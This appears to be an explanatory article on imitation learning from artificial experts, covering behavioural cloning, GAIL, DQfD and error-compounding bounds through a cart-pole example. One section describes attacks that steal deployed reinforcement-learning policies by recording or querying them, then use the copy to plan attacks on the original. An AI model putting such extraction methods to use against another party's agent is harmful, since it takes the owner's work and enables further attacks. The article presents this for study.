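# Imitation Learning from Artificial Experts

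## What is imitation learning from an artificial expert?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by copying the behaviour of an expert that can already do it. In the usual example, the expert is a person. Someone steers a simulated robot with a keyboard, a recorder stores what the robot's surroundings looked like and which key the person pressed, and a neural network learns to press the same keys. But the expert can also be a program. Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2021) include both human experts and "artificially created agents" in the opening sentence of their survey of the field, *Imitation Learning*. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, count any proficient agent as an expert, "human or otherwise".

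An artificial expert is a program whose behavior another program, called the student, learns to imitate. The expert can be a hand-written controller, a planner that searches ahead through possible moves, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, or a language model. Using a program instead of a person as the expert changes the training procedure little, but it lets the student find out much more about the expert. It also raises a security problem, because anyone who can observe an agent may be able to train a copy of it.

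### The cart-pole task

The example throughout is a small control problem called cart-pole. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart that rolls along a frictionless track, and a controller must keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. The rules below follow Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the documentation for the standard software version.

At each step the controller receives four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Together they make up the **state**. The controller then chooses an **action**, which here is one of two pushes of fixed force. Every step earns a **reward** of 1. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees from vertical, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The **return** is the total reward over the episode, so in cart-pole it is simply the number of steps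 the pole stayed up, and 500 is a perfect score. (An older version stops at 200 steps. Some of the research on copying policies uses it, so a score of 200 can mean perfection in one paper and a dropped pole in another.)

The standard mathematical form for such problems is the **Markov decision process**. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, the rewards in a perfect cart-pole episode add up to 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or about 99.3, instead of 500. Learning algorithms commonly optimise the discounted sum, but researchers usually report the undiscounted sum.

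"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Cart-pole's four numbers satisfy this condition, but without the two velocities, the other two alone would not, because a pole leaning three degrees and falling looks the same as a pole leaning three degrees on its way back up. The two common remedies are to feed the controller several recent observations at once or to use a network with memory (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*).

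A **policy** is the rule an agent uses to choose actions. It is usually a neural network, and π(a | s) is the probability it gives to action a in state s. For example, a cart-pole policy might give "push left" a probability of 0.9 and "push right" 0.1 in some state, while a deterministic policy would give one action a probability of 1. Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error. The agent acts and collects rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to higher returns more likely. Over many episodes, the cart-pole policy goes from nearly random pushes to pushes that keep the pole up.

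Imitation learning trains a student from demonstrations. A **demonstration** is a recorded sequence of states and the expert's actions in them, (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). Ten perfect cart-pole episodes give 5,000 state–action pairs, from which the student must find a policy that acts as the expert does in the states it will meet. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, treats the pairs as labelled examples for ordinary supervised learning. Demonstrations need not include rewards, so a student can learn to balance the pole without any information about how the task is scored.

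### Why imitate an agent that already exists?

The owner of a program that already balances the pole might train a second network to imitate it, mostly to get the same behaviour in a different form. If the owner only wanted a duplicate, copying the file would be enough.

One reason to imitate an artificial expert is to get a smaller network that can do the same task. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) trained small "student" networks on the outputs of "teacher" agents that had learned Atari video games by reinforcement learning. Across ten games, students with a quarter of the original parameters scored higher than their teachers, students about 15 times smaller scored roughly the same, and the smallest, at 4% of the original size, averaged 84% of the teachers' scores. Earlier work had found that training small networks directly by reinforcement learning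 gives considerably worse agents. Rusu and colleagues suggest that a network needs spare capacity while it is learning, because it has to represent a succession of changing policies, and that the finished policy needs much less.

Several agents can also be merged into one. The same team merged ten single-game agents into a single network, which reached 89.3% of the teachers' scores on average. It beat its teacher on five of the ten games, scoring 155% of the teacher's score on Seaquest, but reached only 32% on Space Invaders. Merging can take much less training than the original agents needed. *Lifelong Learning using Eigentasks* (2020) combined two policies for small tasks in the strategy game StarCraft II into one, using about a hundredth of the training batches that the originals had needed. This was a proof of concept on a single pair of tasks, so the ratio should not be treated as a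 general rule.

Sometimes the expert relies on inputs or computing time that will not be available when the system is used. In *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play*, Guo, Singh and colleagues used a planner that played Atari very well by reading the game's memory and simulating up to 10,000 continuations before each move. It took seconds to choose an action, which is far too slow for live play. They used its games to train a student network that took only the last four screen images as input and chose an action in about a ten-thousandth of a second. On Seaquest, the planner scored 3,257, the best-performing type of student scored 2,701, and the leading reinforcement learning agent at the time scored 1,705. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis add that a student can sometimes handle problem instances far larger than a slow algorithmic expert could manage in practice.

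A simpler student may also be easier to verify. An engineer can check a cart-pole policy by hand if it is a weighted sum of four numbers, but not if it is a large network. The evidence for this motive is thinner than for the others. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list safety and interpretability only as goals that researchers add to plain imitation. A proof about the student also does not apply to the expert it learned from.

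Imitation can also be a starting point for further learning. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) describes transfer between policies as a way to get stronger agents sooner and on harder problems. Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD) trains an agent first on an expert's recorded behaviour and then with ordinary reward-based learning, so the agent can surpass the expert.

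Unlike the other reasons, the last one does not assume that the expert's owner is willing. Companies sell products that run on trained policies, and Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) name the driving firms Wayve and Mobileye as examples in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*. Such products generally keep the network hidden, so a competitor cannot copy it directly, but it may be able to record what the product does and train a student on the recording.

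### Levels of access to an expert

How well any of this works depends heavily on what the expert gives away. There are five levels, from least to most:

| Access | What the student gets in cart-pole | From a person | From a program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watching states only | The motion of cart and pole, without the pushes | Yes, for instance on video | Yes |
| Watching states and actions | The motion and every push | Yes, if someone records the controls | Yes |
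| Querying chosen states | The expert's push in any state the student's trainer picks | Slowly and at a cost | Yes |
| Reading action probabilities or values | "Left 0.9, right 0.1", or the return to expect after each push | No | Yes, if the owner exposes them |
| Holding the weights | The network itself | No | Yes, if the owner hands them over |

The gap between the first two levels depends on the task. In cart-pole it is narrow, because the cart's velocity jumps one way or the other after each push, and an observer who knows how the cart responds can work out which push it was. In other tasks, the actions may be much harder to recover. Methods that don't need the actions are attractive because they can use much more data. *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018) points out that methods that require known actions often need data recorded specially for the purpose.

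An artificial expert can answer more queries than a person could reasonably be asked to. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) used both kinds of expert with DAgger, a method that asks the expert what it would have done in the states the student reached. For a kart-racing game, a person supplied the steering for roughly 1,000 game images in each of 20 rounds. At the game's five decisions a second, that comes to a little over an hour of steering. For Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planner, which labelled 5,000 states a round, or 100,000 in all. Programs can still be slow to query. Guo and colleagues' planner needed a few days on a multicore computer to play 800 games. Trained networks answer almost instantly, and *PolyTask* (2023) uses this speed to merge several single-task policies by having each one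 relabel every state stored from its own training.

The fourth level has no real human counterpart. A driver can report having turned right but cannot reliably put a number on how close the decision was. A network computes such numbers in order to choose an action. Some networks output a probability for each action. Others, including the Atari agents that Rusu and colleagues copied, output **action values**, written Q(s, a), which give the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Training a student on this full output is called policy distillation. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish distillation from imitation learning, which they say uses only the chosen action. The distinction is useful because the two students receive different data, but both learn a policy from an expert's behaviour, and much of the research on artificial experts is on distillation.

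Someone who has the expert's weights can compute everything in the rows above and can duplicate the expert without imitation. Most owners who shrink or merge their own agents have the weights. An outsider usually has access only to the first two or three levels.

### From copied controllers to copied agents

A program was learning cart-pole from another program some sixty years ago. Bernard Widrow, an engineer at Stanford, built a one-neuron network called Adaline, and *Control Applications of Neural Nets*, a set of lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College, describes how he taught it to balance a pole. Adaline took in the same four numbers that today's version of cart-pole uses, "observed" a controller that already worked, and learned to produce the appropriate force. Widrow did his early work on the problem with F. W. Smith, and Stanford University's *Publications of Bernard Widrow* lists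 their joint paper on pattern-recognising control systems under 1964. Adaline is an early exception to the standard account, given by Chen and colleagues, in which imitation learning began with human experts and moved on to programs later, though that account is fair as a history of definitions.

In a later version by Tolat and Widrow, the input was a pair of 5-by-11-pixel images taken a tenth of a second apart. Velocities can be worked out from two images, but not from a single one. A network with 110 weights, one per pixel, was enough to balance the pole.

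Planners became the typical artificial expert once computers could search ahead through a game. The Super Mario Bros. planner of Ross and colleagues had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate exactly what a move would do, while the student worked from features of the screen image. Guo and colleagues used a planner for Atari games in 2014. Both planners were algorithms that had information the student lacked and had not been trained. In 2015 Rusu and colleagues used trained reinforcement learning agents as experts, and by then the expert and the student could be networks of the same design.

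These researchers had built or trained the expert themselves, so none of them treated it as something to protect. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, looked at the same methods from an attacker's side. Imitation learning typically concerns human demonstrations, they wrote, but it is "straightforward to deduce" that its techniques also apply to artificial experts such as reinforcement learning agents. If so, an adversary can use them to replicate an agent and then use the replica to plan attacks on the original. They tested the idea on cart-pole agents, using DQfD to copy them. Chen and colleagues went further and formally defined the theft of a policy. They count a copy as faithful if its actions stay, on average, within a set distance of the target's. Their condition for successful imitation is the same except for the letter used for the bound. The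 equivalence they prove between the two therefore reflects the fact that two research communities had been working on one problem, more than any discovery about networks. They present their attack as the first of its kind on deep reinforcement learning, although Behzadan and Hsu had described one the year before.

The two papers give the outsider somewhat different powers. Behzadan and Hsu's adversary only watches the target while copying it, but it sees the target's rewards as well as its states and actions, and it has a replica of the environment to practise in. Chen and colleagues' adversary doesn't know the target's design, weights or training algorithm and cannot see its action probabilities. It may run the target in a normal environment but not tamper with the states. Their proof, however, assumes that the adversary can pick states at random and feed them to the target, which is querying,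 a level of access above watching. A product that lets customers observe it but not set its inputs allows watching but not the querying that the proof assumes.

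## Why do methods made for human demonstrations work on trained policies?

An imitation learning algorithm runs the same calculation on recorded states and actions whether they come from a person or a neural network. The results can still differ, because the algorithm's mathematical guarantees depend on assumptions about the expert that people often violate but trained policies often satisfy by construction.

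The three most important methods for copying agents are behavioural cloning, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and DQfD. Behavioural cloning is the simplest. Chen and colleagues used GAIL, and Behzadan and Hsu used DQfD.

### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning looks for the student under which the expert's recorded actions are most probable. In its usual form, training minimises the **log loss**, a sum over all recorded state–action pairs:

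Σ −log π(a | s)

Suppose the cart-pole expert pushed left in some state. A student that gives "left" a probability of 0.9 in that state adds 0.11 to the loss, one that gives it 0.5 adds 0.69, and one that gives it 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total loss over, say, the 5,000 pairs from ten perfect episodes.

This amounts to maximum likelihood estimation on whole episodes. The probability that a policy produces a particular episode is the product of the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability P(s′ | s, a) for each transition. The student's weights affect only the action probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the other terms drop out because they are constant with respect to the weights. The student can therefore be trained without knowing the physics of the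 cart or running it.

The calculation uses only the expert's recorded state-action pairs. The expert does not have to be good at the task. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines the expert as "an arbitrary policy" and measures the student against that policy, regardless of its score.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Cloning fits one decision at a time. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compare the two policies' behaviour as a whole, using what they call the **occupancy measure**:

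ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

A policy's occupancy measure is roughly how often each state–action pair turns up when the policy runs, with later steps counting for less. An expert that keeps the cart near the centre of the track has nearly all its occupancy there. A student that copies most pushes correctly but lets the cart wander has a visibly different occupancy measure. Each occupancy measure corresponds to only one policy, so a student that matches the expert's measure exactly has the same policy as the expert.

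GAIL trains two networks against each other. The discriminator D takes a state–action pair and outputs a number between 0 and 1. In Ho and Ermon's convention, an output near 1 marks the pair as the student's and an output near 0 marks it as the expert's. Training looks for the student that minimises, and the discriminator that maximises,

E_student[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

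where E is an average over the pairs that each policy produces, H(π) is the randomness of the student's policy, and λ sets how much that randomness counts. (Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on all but one of their tasks.) Each round of training has three steps:

1. Run the student in the environment and record its state–action pairs.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that it separates those pairs from the expert's more reliably.
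3. Treat log D(s, a) as a cost and improve the student with a step of reinforcement learning. Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far a policy can move in one update.

If the expert always keeps the cart within two units of the centre, the discriminator soon learns to flag the student's visits beyond that range. A state-action pair with D = 0.99 has a cost of about −0.01, while a pair with D = 0.5, which the discriminator cannot attribute to either the expert or the student, has a cost of −0.69. Lower costs are better, so the student moves towards states and pushes that look like the expert's.

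With the best possible discriminator for a given student, the first two terms together equal the **Jensen–Shannon divergence** between the two occupancy measures, up to a constant. This divergence adds up how far each distribution is from the average of the two. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, in which case the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere.

GAIL doesn't need rewards or query the expert during training. But the student has to practise in the environment, and Ho and Ermon report that this took about as many steps as TRPO had needed to train the expert from rewards.

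### Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, had in mind an engineer who holds logs of a system running under "a previous controller (either human or machine)" and wants a better one. The DQfD student is a network that estimates action values Q(s, a). It trains first on the logs alone, minimising a weighted sum of four losses:

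J(Q) = J_DQ(Q) + λ₁J_n(Q) + λ₂J_E(Q) + λ₃J_L2(Q)

- **The one-step loss, J_DQ,** makes neighbouring values consistent. If the best push in the next cart-pole state is worth 95, this push should be worth 1 + 0.99 × 95 = 95.05, and the loss is the squared difference between that figure and the network's own estimate.
- **The n-step loss, J_n,** does the same over ten recorded steps, so that what happened late in an episode reaches the values of earlier states sooner.
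- **The margin loss, J_E,** ties the values to the expert's choices. Write a_E for the push the expert chose, and let l(a) be a margin that is 0 for that push and 0.8 for any other. The loss is then maxₐ[Q(s, a) + l(a)] − Q(s, a_E).
- **The regularisation loss, J_L2,** penalises large weights, to stop the network from memorising a small set of demonstrations.

The margin loss is needed because demonstrations include only the actions that the expert took. If the expert always pushes right in some state, the data don't include the result of a left push, and the network's value for it could be anything. The one-step loss uses the highest value in the next state, so if an untried push happened to have a high value, the error would spread to the estimates for earlier states. The margin loss pushes such values down. Suppose the network values the expert's push at 95.0 and the other at 94.5. With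 a margin of 0.8, the loss is (94.5 + 0.8) − 95.0 = 0.3, and it reaches zero once the other push's value has fallen to 94.2. With the margin loss alone, the network would choose the expert's actions, but its values would no longer estimate returns, so later learning from rewards would start from unreliable estimates.

DQfD needs rewards as well as states and actions, because two of its four losses contain the reward. In cart-pole, an observer can fill in the rewards, since every step earns 1. The reward function behind a commercial product is likely to be harder to obtain.

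After this first phase, the student acts on its own, and the margin loss applies only to the expert's data. In 14 of the 42 Atari games that Hester and colleagues tested, the student eventually outscored the best demonstration. A comparison student that only imitated scored below the demonstrator in every game. Outscoring the expert is less useful to someone who wants a faithful copy than to an engineer who wants a better controller.

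| Method | What the recording must contain | Does the student practise in the environment? | What training reduces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural cloning | States and actions | No | Log loss on the expert's actions |
| GAIL | States and actions | Yes | Divergence between the two occupancy measures |
| DQfD | States, actions and rewards | After a first phase on recordings alone | Inconsistent action values, and preferences that differ from the expert's |

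### How small errors compound

A policy's actions affect which states it reaches next. A cloned student trains on the expert's states, so one wrong action can take it to a state the expert never visited, where it has no training data and is more likely to err again. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can reduce the student's performance.

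Take an expert that always chooses the same action in a given state, and a task of T steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each. Let εₜ be the probability that the student disagrees with the expert at step t of the expert's own episodes, and let ε be the average of these probabilities, so that they add up to Tε. Now let the student run. Until its first error it is in exactly the situation the expert would have been in, so the probability that its first error comes at step t is at most εₜ. The demonstrations don't cover what happens next, so assume the worst, which is that the student earns nothing from then on. It loses at most T. The expected loss is therefore at most

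ε₁T + ε₂T + … + ε_T T = T × Tε = T²ε

For cart-pole, with T = 500 and ε = 0.001, that comes to 250 steps, so a student that copies 99.9% of the expert's pushes could lose half of a perfect score. If errors did not compound, the same student would make an average of one wrong push every two episodes and lose half a step per episode.

The worst case can occur, but only if all of the student's errors fall on the first step, so that half of its episodes begin with a wrong push, and a single wrong push ruins the episode. If the errors are spread evenly over the 500 steps and any one of them still ruins the episode, the expected loss is about 107. In actual cart-pole, a good controller can usually correct one bad push with the next. Ross and colleagues give a second bound for such cases, uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. With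 u = 2, the loss would be at most one step. But here ε is the error rate in the states that the student itself reaches, and cloning controls the error rate only in the states that the expert reaches.

These errors compound whether the expert is a person or a program. Ross and colleagues cloned a planner that played Super Mario Bros. and found that the student often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped over an obstacle from a distance, so its demonstrations never included Mario standing right next to one. More demonstrations did not help this student, or another that learned kart racing from a human driver whose laps were all much alike.

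### Log loss and long episodes

The T² in this bound became a standard argument for methods that query the expert during training, such as DAgger. Foster and colleagues weakened the argument considerably. They proved that if the expert is deterministic and the student's model class contains it, cloning with log loss costs, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrated episodes, R is the largest possible total reward, and |Π| is the number of policies in the model class. The bound does not include T explicitly. In cart-pole, R is 500 because each step earns 1, so the bound on the loss in steps still grows in proportion to the length of the episode, but it stays constant as a share of a perfect score.

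If the class held 1,000 candidate policies and δ were 0.05, the loss would be at most 85/n of a perfect score. About 1,700 episodes would then guarantee a loss of no more than 5%, whether each episode lasted 500 steps or 5,000. Real networks can represent far more than 1,000 policies, so this example only illustrates how the bound behaves and can't be used to estimate how many demonstrations a network needs in practice.

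The new result is consistent with the T²ε bound. The older bound takes the error rate as given, while Foster and colleagues work out what n demonstrations can achieve. Their proof uses the probability p that student and expert disagree anywhere in an episode. The student loses at most R × p. Because the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement, p is the same whether the expert or the student is in control. A measurement of p on the expert's episodes therefore applies to the student's too, with no penalty for drift. Training on log loss reduces p in proportion to 1/n.

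The older analysis instead bounded the error rate per step and then multiplied it by T, as if each error occurred in a different episode. But under Foster and colleagues' assumptions, the per-step rate approaches its upper limit only if the errors are concentrated in a few episodes. Both parts of the older argument are correct for their own worst cases, but the errors cannot be spread out and concentrated at the same time, so the two worst cases cannot occur together.

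This result depends on the expert being deterministic. If the expert chooses at random between actions, the loss shrinks only as 1/√n, and in tasks that pay a reward at every step, the number of episodes needed can again grow with T². Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in the worst case, even one that queries the expert. Unlike a human driver, however, a trained policy can be switched to act deterministically. A cart-pole network that outputs "left 0.9, right 0.1" can either push left nine times out of ten or always take the likelier action. Foster and colleagues recorded their demonstrations the second way.

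Foster and colleagues used trained networks as the experts in their experiments. One controlled a simulated two-legged walker and another played the Atari game Beamrider. Both were trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. As episodes grew from 50 steps to 500, the share of the expert's reward that the student lost stayed about the same for the walker and fell slightly for Beamrider. On a third task, in which a small language model had to close brackets in the right order, the loss grew with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert, which becomes more complex as the strings get longer and so needs a larger model class to contain it.

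Continuous actions are a further limit, because a student that has to choose a force as a real number, instead of choosing left or right, is always at least slightly wrong. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the resulting error can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even when the physical system is stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) calls the setting of the log-loss result ill-suited to continuous control because the student would have to match the expert in a sense that is not feasible there. The walker in Foster and colleagues' experiment had continuous actions and showed no such growth, so errors can grow exponentially but don't always. Robotics researchers still take compounding errors seriously, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*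 (2026) notes that they are a common reason for having robots carry out several actions before the policy receives a new observation.

### What the guarantees assume about the expert

Apart from determinism, guarantees of this kind assume that the expert has no memory, that it does not change, and that the student's model class can represent it.

A **memoryless** expert chooses its action from the current state alone. A cart-pole network that takes in four numbers and keeps nothing between steps is memoryless, so a student that receives the same four numbers has all the information the expert used. A person also relies on memory and plans, and reacts to the screen with a short delay. Recordings of a person may therefore show different actions in the same state, for reasons that were not recorded. Hester and colleagues thought their human player might have used "information that is not available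 in the agent's state representation".

Programs can break this assumption too. A policy with a recurrent network carries a memory from step to step. The Super Mario Bros. planner used information that its student lacked, so it could choose different moves in two situations that looked the same to the student.

A **fixed** expert follows one policy throughout the recording. A network with frozen weights does this, whereas a person gets better with practice and worse when tired. A deployed agent stays fixed only until its owner updates it. Recordings that span an update contain a mixture of two policies, which in general no single memoryless policy can reproduce.

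The last assumption, which theorists call **realisability**, is that some setting of the student's weights reproduces the expert. If the student has the same architecture and inputs as the expert, the expert's own weights are such a setting. Foster and colleagues gave their students the experts' architectures for this reason. Hester and colleagues make the same point about an earlier method, in which a trained Atari agent provided demonstrations for a student of identical design. When they used a human player instead, the imitating student in most games could not fully match the player's actions, even on the recordings it had trained on.

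Realisability guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training may still fail to find them. It is the easiest of the three assumptions to violate. An outsider who copies a product doesn't know its architecture, and an owner who distils a large network into a small one deliberately gives up the guarantee. Foster and colleagues show that if the best student in the class still disagrees with the expert at some small rate, the loss from that disagreement can grow with T², as in the older bound.

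How easy an expert is to imitate depends on how well it meets the method's assumptions, not on whether it is a program. A small feed-forward network that always takes its most likely action meets all of them if the student has the same design. A planner with access to hidden information violates two of them, and may be harder to clone than a person who plays simply and consistently.

### The experts in the original experiments

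Researchers developed these methods with human and artificial experts at the same time. Ross and Bagnell's 2010 paper used a human expert for one game and a planner for another, and the DAgger paper used the same pair.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL using only trained policies as experts, which they produced by running TRPO on nine control tasks, from cart-pole to a simulated humanoid that had to walk. Each demonstration held only about 50 state–action pairs. On cart-pole and the other two classic tasks, GAIL beat cloning every time. On the humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never got beyond 60% of the expert's performance, on a scale where a random policy scores zero. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, a simple reaching movement.

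Trained experts are convenient for this kind of work because they produce as many demonstrations as an experimenter wants, and their scores are known, so "60% of the expert" has a definite meaning. There is direct evidence that GAIL can copy a trained policy, but using it on human demonstrations required a further step.

DQfD, the method Behzadan and Hsu chose, is the only one of the three whose original tests relied wholly on a person. Hester and colleagues had a human player play each game between three and twelve times.

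### Chen and colleagues' theorem

Chen and colleagues tried to define precisely how copying an agent relates to imitating one. They count a theft as successful only if, for every sequence of T states, the copy's actions are within an average distance ξ of the target's and the expected total rewards of the two are within δ of each other. An imitation algorithm has to meet only the condition on actions, with a tolerance of ε.

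According to the theorem, an adversary with such an algorithm can carry out the theft if the two problems have the same hypothesis class (the set of policies under consideration), the actions on which copy and target are expected to differ have a total reward below δ, and ξ ≤ ε.

The last condition should be ε ≤ ξ, not ξ ≤ ε. If the imitation tolerance ε is 0.1 and the theft tolerance ξ is 0.05, a copy at a distance of 0.08 is a successful imitation but not a successful theft. The error doesn't affect the experiments, because Chen and colleagues set the two tolerances equal.

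The treatment of rewards is a more serious problem. The proof adds up the rewards of both policies on the same sequence of states, as though the copy's actions had no effect on where it went next. On the states of a perfect episode, a cart-pole policy that always pushes left would earn 1 at every step, just as the expert does, so the difference in reward would be zero. If it controlled the cart, the pole would fall almost at once. This policy would still not qualify as a good copy under the theorem, because its actions are too far from the target's. But the same omission affects good copies. A student with an error rate of 0.001 differs from its target on half an action per episode on average, so the theorem would limit its loss to about half a step, whereas the bound is 250 steps once drift is included.

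The words "for every sequence" partly solve this problem. A copy that acted like the target on every possible sequence would also do so in the states it drifted into, and Ross and colleagues' uTε bound would then apply. But no finite set of demonstrations can establish that a copy matches the target on every sequence. Chen and colleagues write that GAIL is easily converted into an algorithm of the required kind, but GAIL compares the two policies only on the states they visit.

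Chen and colleagues also misread their own first condition. They prove the theorem for problems with the same hypothesis class, but then restate the requirement as a need to use the target's training algorithm, and they build the first stage of their attack around identifying that algorithm. A hypothesis class is a set of policies determined by the network's architecture and inputs. A training algorithm picks one policy from that set, and different algorithms can search the same set. For example, their cart-pole agents were trained with five algorithms, four of which used networks with the same two hidden layers of 64 units.

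Matching the algorithm may still help in practice, and Chen and colleagues report that it did, but the theorem does not explain why. Matching is also not always necessary. Behzadan and Hsu trained DQfD students, which learn action values, on recordings of agents trained by PPO and by another algorithm that adjusts action probabilities directly. The copies were good enough to use for planning attacks.

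## How do a trained policy's demonstrations differ from a person's?

The guarantees for behavioural cloning are strongest when the expert always takes the same action in the same state. A trained policy with its randomness switched off does this, but people often don't. They hesitate, try something else after a failed grip, struggle with the controls, and stop when the result looks good enough. An algorithm that suits one kind of data can therefore fail on the other. These differences are not absolute, since trained policies can also be jerky, inconsistent or bad at the task.

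### Several ways of acting in the same state

On a ring of 2n positions, a goal directly opposite the start is n steps away in both directions. An expert that always walks clockwise and an expert that always walks anticlockwise therefore both reach it in n steps, the fewest possible. If a memoryless student is trained on both experts, with equally many moves from each at every position, its log loss is lowest when it gives each direction a probability of 0.5. The student then chooses a direction at random at every step, so it takes a random walk.

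Let h(x) be the expected number of steps left when the student is x positions clockwise of the start. One step takes it to x − 1 or x + 1 with equal probability, so

h(x) = 1 + ½h(x − 1) + ½h(x + 1)

h is zero at the goal, where x is n or −n. The solution is h(x) = n² − x², which gives n² steps from the start. For n = 5, the student needs 25 steps on average, while either expert needs 5. For n = 50, the student needs 2,500 and either expert needs 50.

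Other kinds of student can do even worse. If the student always takes the likelier direction, small chance imbalances in the data determine its direction at each position, and it will move back and forth forever between two neighbouring positions that point towards each other. If the student outputs a single number and training minimises squared error, standing still is the best compromise between one step clockwise and one step anticlockwise.

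The damage depends on how much the experts' paths overlap. If both experts had always started opposite the goal, each half of the ring would contain only one expert's moves, and the student would choose a direction at random once and then walk straight to the goal. If the recordings are whole episodes that begin equally often at every position, each expert supplies most of the moves on its own final approach to the goal. For n = 5, the student then averages about nine steps.

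The experts in this example need not be people. Two reinforcement learning runs with different random seeds could settle on opposite directions, and pooling their demonstrations would produce the same coin tosses. An owner could even mix policies deliberately to make copying harder. Data pooled from several trained agents may therefore lack the consistency of data from a single trained policy.

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), usually called robomimic after its software, measured how pooling several people's demonstrations affects a clone's success. In one simulated task, a robot arm picked up a square nut and placed it on a rod. A clone trained on 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator succeeded 79% of the time. With 300 demonstrations from six operators, success fell to 53%. The six differed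 in both skill and strategy, so the drop reflects both.

### Pauses

Pauses are also a form of mixed behaviour. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who stops to think before acting. In that state, doing nothing has a high probability and the useful action has a low one.

Always taking the most likely action is safe for a student that copies a policy that acts without pausing, but it can freeze a student that copies a person, because people pause. Suppose someone waits a second before closing a robot's gripper, and the recorder stores 20 actions a second. The data then contain 20 idle actions and one closing action in practically the same state, so the student gives the closing action a probability of 1/21, or about 5%. If it samples its actions, it waits about as long as the person did, on average. If it always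 takes the most likely action, it never closes the gripper.

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Human Demonstrations*, counted moments when a simulated arm was almost still and its gripper was unchanged. They found 3,007 in people's demonstrations, about two for every three recordings, and none in those from two kinds of reinforcement learning agent. Idle steps delay the reward, so training tends to remove them.

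### Memory of earlier steps

After a failed grip, a person may try a different angle even if the scene looks the same. A student that receives only the current observation cannot reproduce this. Mandlekar and colleagues compared ordinary cloning with cloning by a recurrent network, which has a memory. When both were trained on data from experienced operators, memory raised success from 17% to 71% on a long task in which one robot arm hands a hammer to another.

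Memory also made mixed data more useful. On the square-nut task, adding 100 demonstrations by the two least experienced operators to 100 by the two best lowered the ordinary clone's success rate from 59% to 47%, but raised the rate for the student with memory from 66% to 73%. One possible reason, suggested by the ring, is that a student that remembers its last step can keep going in the same direction, even if it learned from both experts.

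It is harder to say how much of this benefit comes from people's use of memory, because the large gains came on tasks for which Mandlekar and colleagues had no machine-generated data. In a simpler task, moving a drinks can between bins, memory added 4 percentage points to the success rate with machine data, 5 with one experienced person's data and 14 with data from six people. The student with memory reached the maximum of 100% on both human datasets, so the test may understate its advantage there. Still, memory did not clearly help more with the one person's data than with the machine's.

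### Control devices

A trained policy outputs the robot's actions directly, but a person must produce them through a device. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, treat the device as a function applied to the person's intended action, so the student learns from the person and device combined.

In one test, a single demonstrator recorded 100 demonstrations of each of three tasks with each of three methods: guiding the arm by hand, moving a virtual-reality controller, and using a SpaceMouse, a kind of joystick. Students trained on the hand-guided demonstrations were the best at opening a drawer and turning over a glass. They did worse at pressing a bottle of hand sanitiser, because the recordings contained the arm's positions but not the force of the push. When the robot replayed the positions, it didn't press hard enough, and the correction that Li and colleagues added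 made the actions jerky.

The best results on the drawer and the glass came from combining a small amount of hand-guided data with virtual-reality data, which covered a wider range of states. So variety in demonstrations can help a student by showing it more states, though conflicting actions in the same state make learning harder.

Devices also affect smoothness. *RDGen* (Zhu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, while a robot arm moved a cube into a box. Jerk averaged 2.7 metres per second cubed when a person controlled the arm remotely and 0.5 when a policy trained by reinforcement learning controlled it. But Zhu and colleagues had penalised detours from a straight path during training and kept only clean, successful runs. One of the two kinds of agent that Yang and colleagues tested was jerkier than people. It used PPO in its usual form for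 continuous control, which draws each action at random from a bell curve centred on the network's output.

### Goals other than the coded reward

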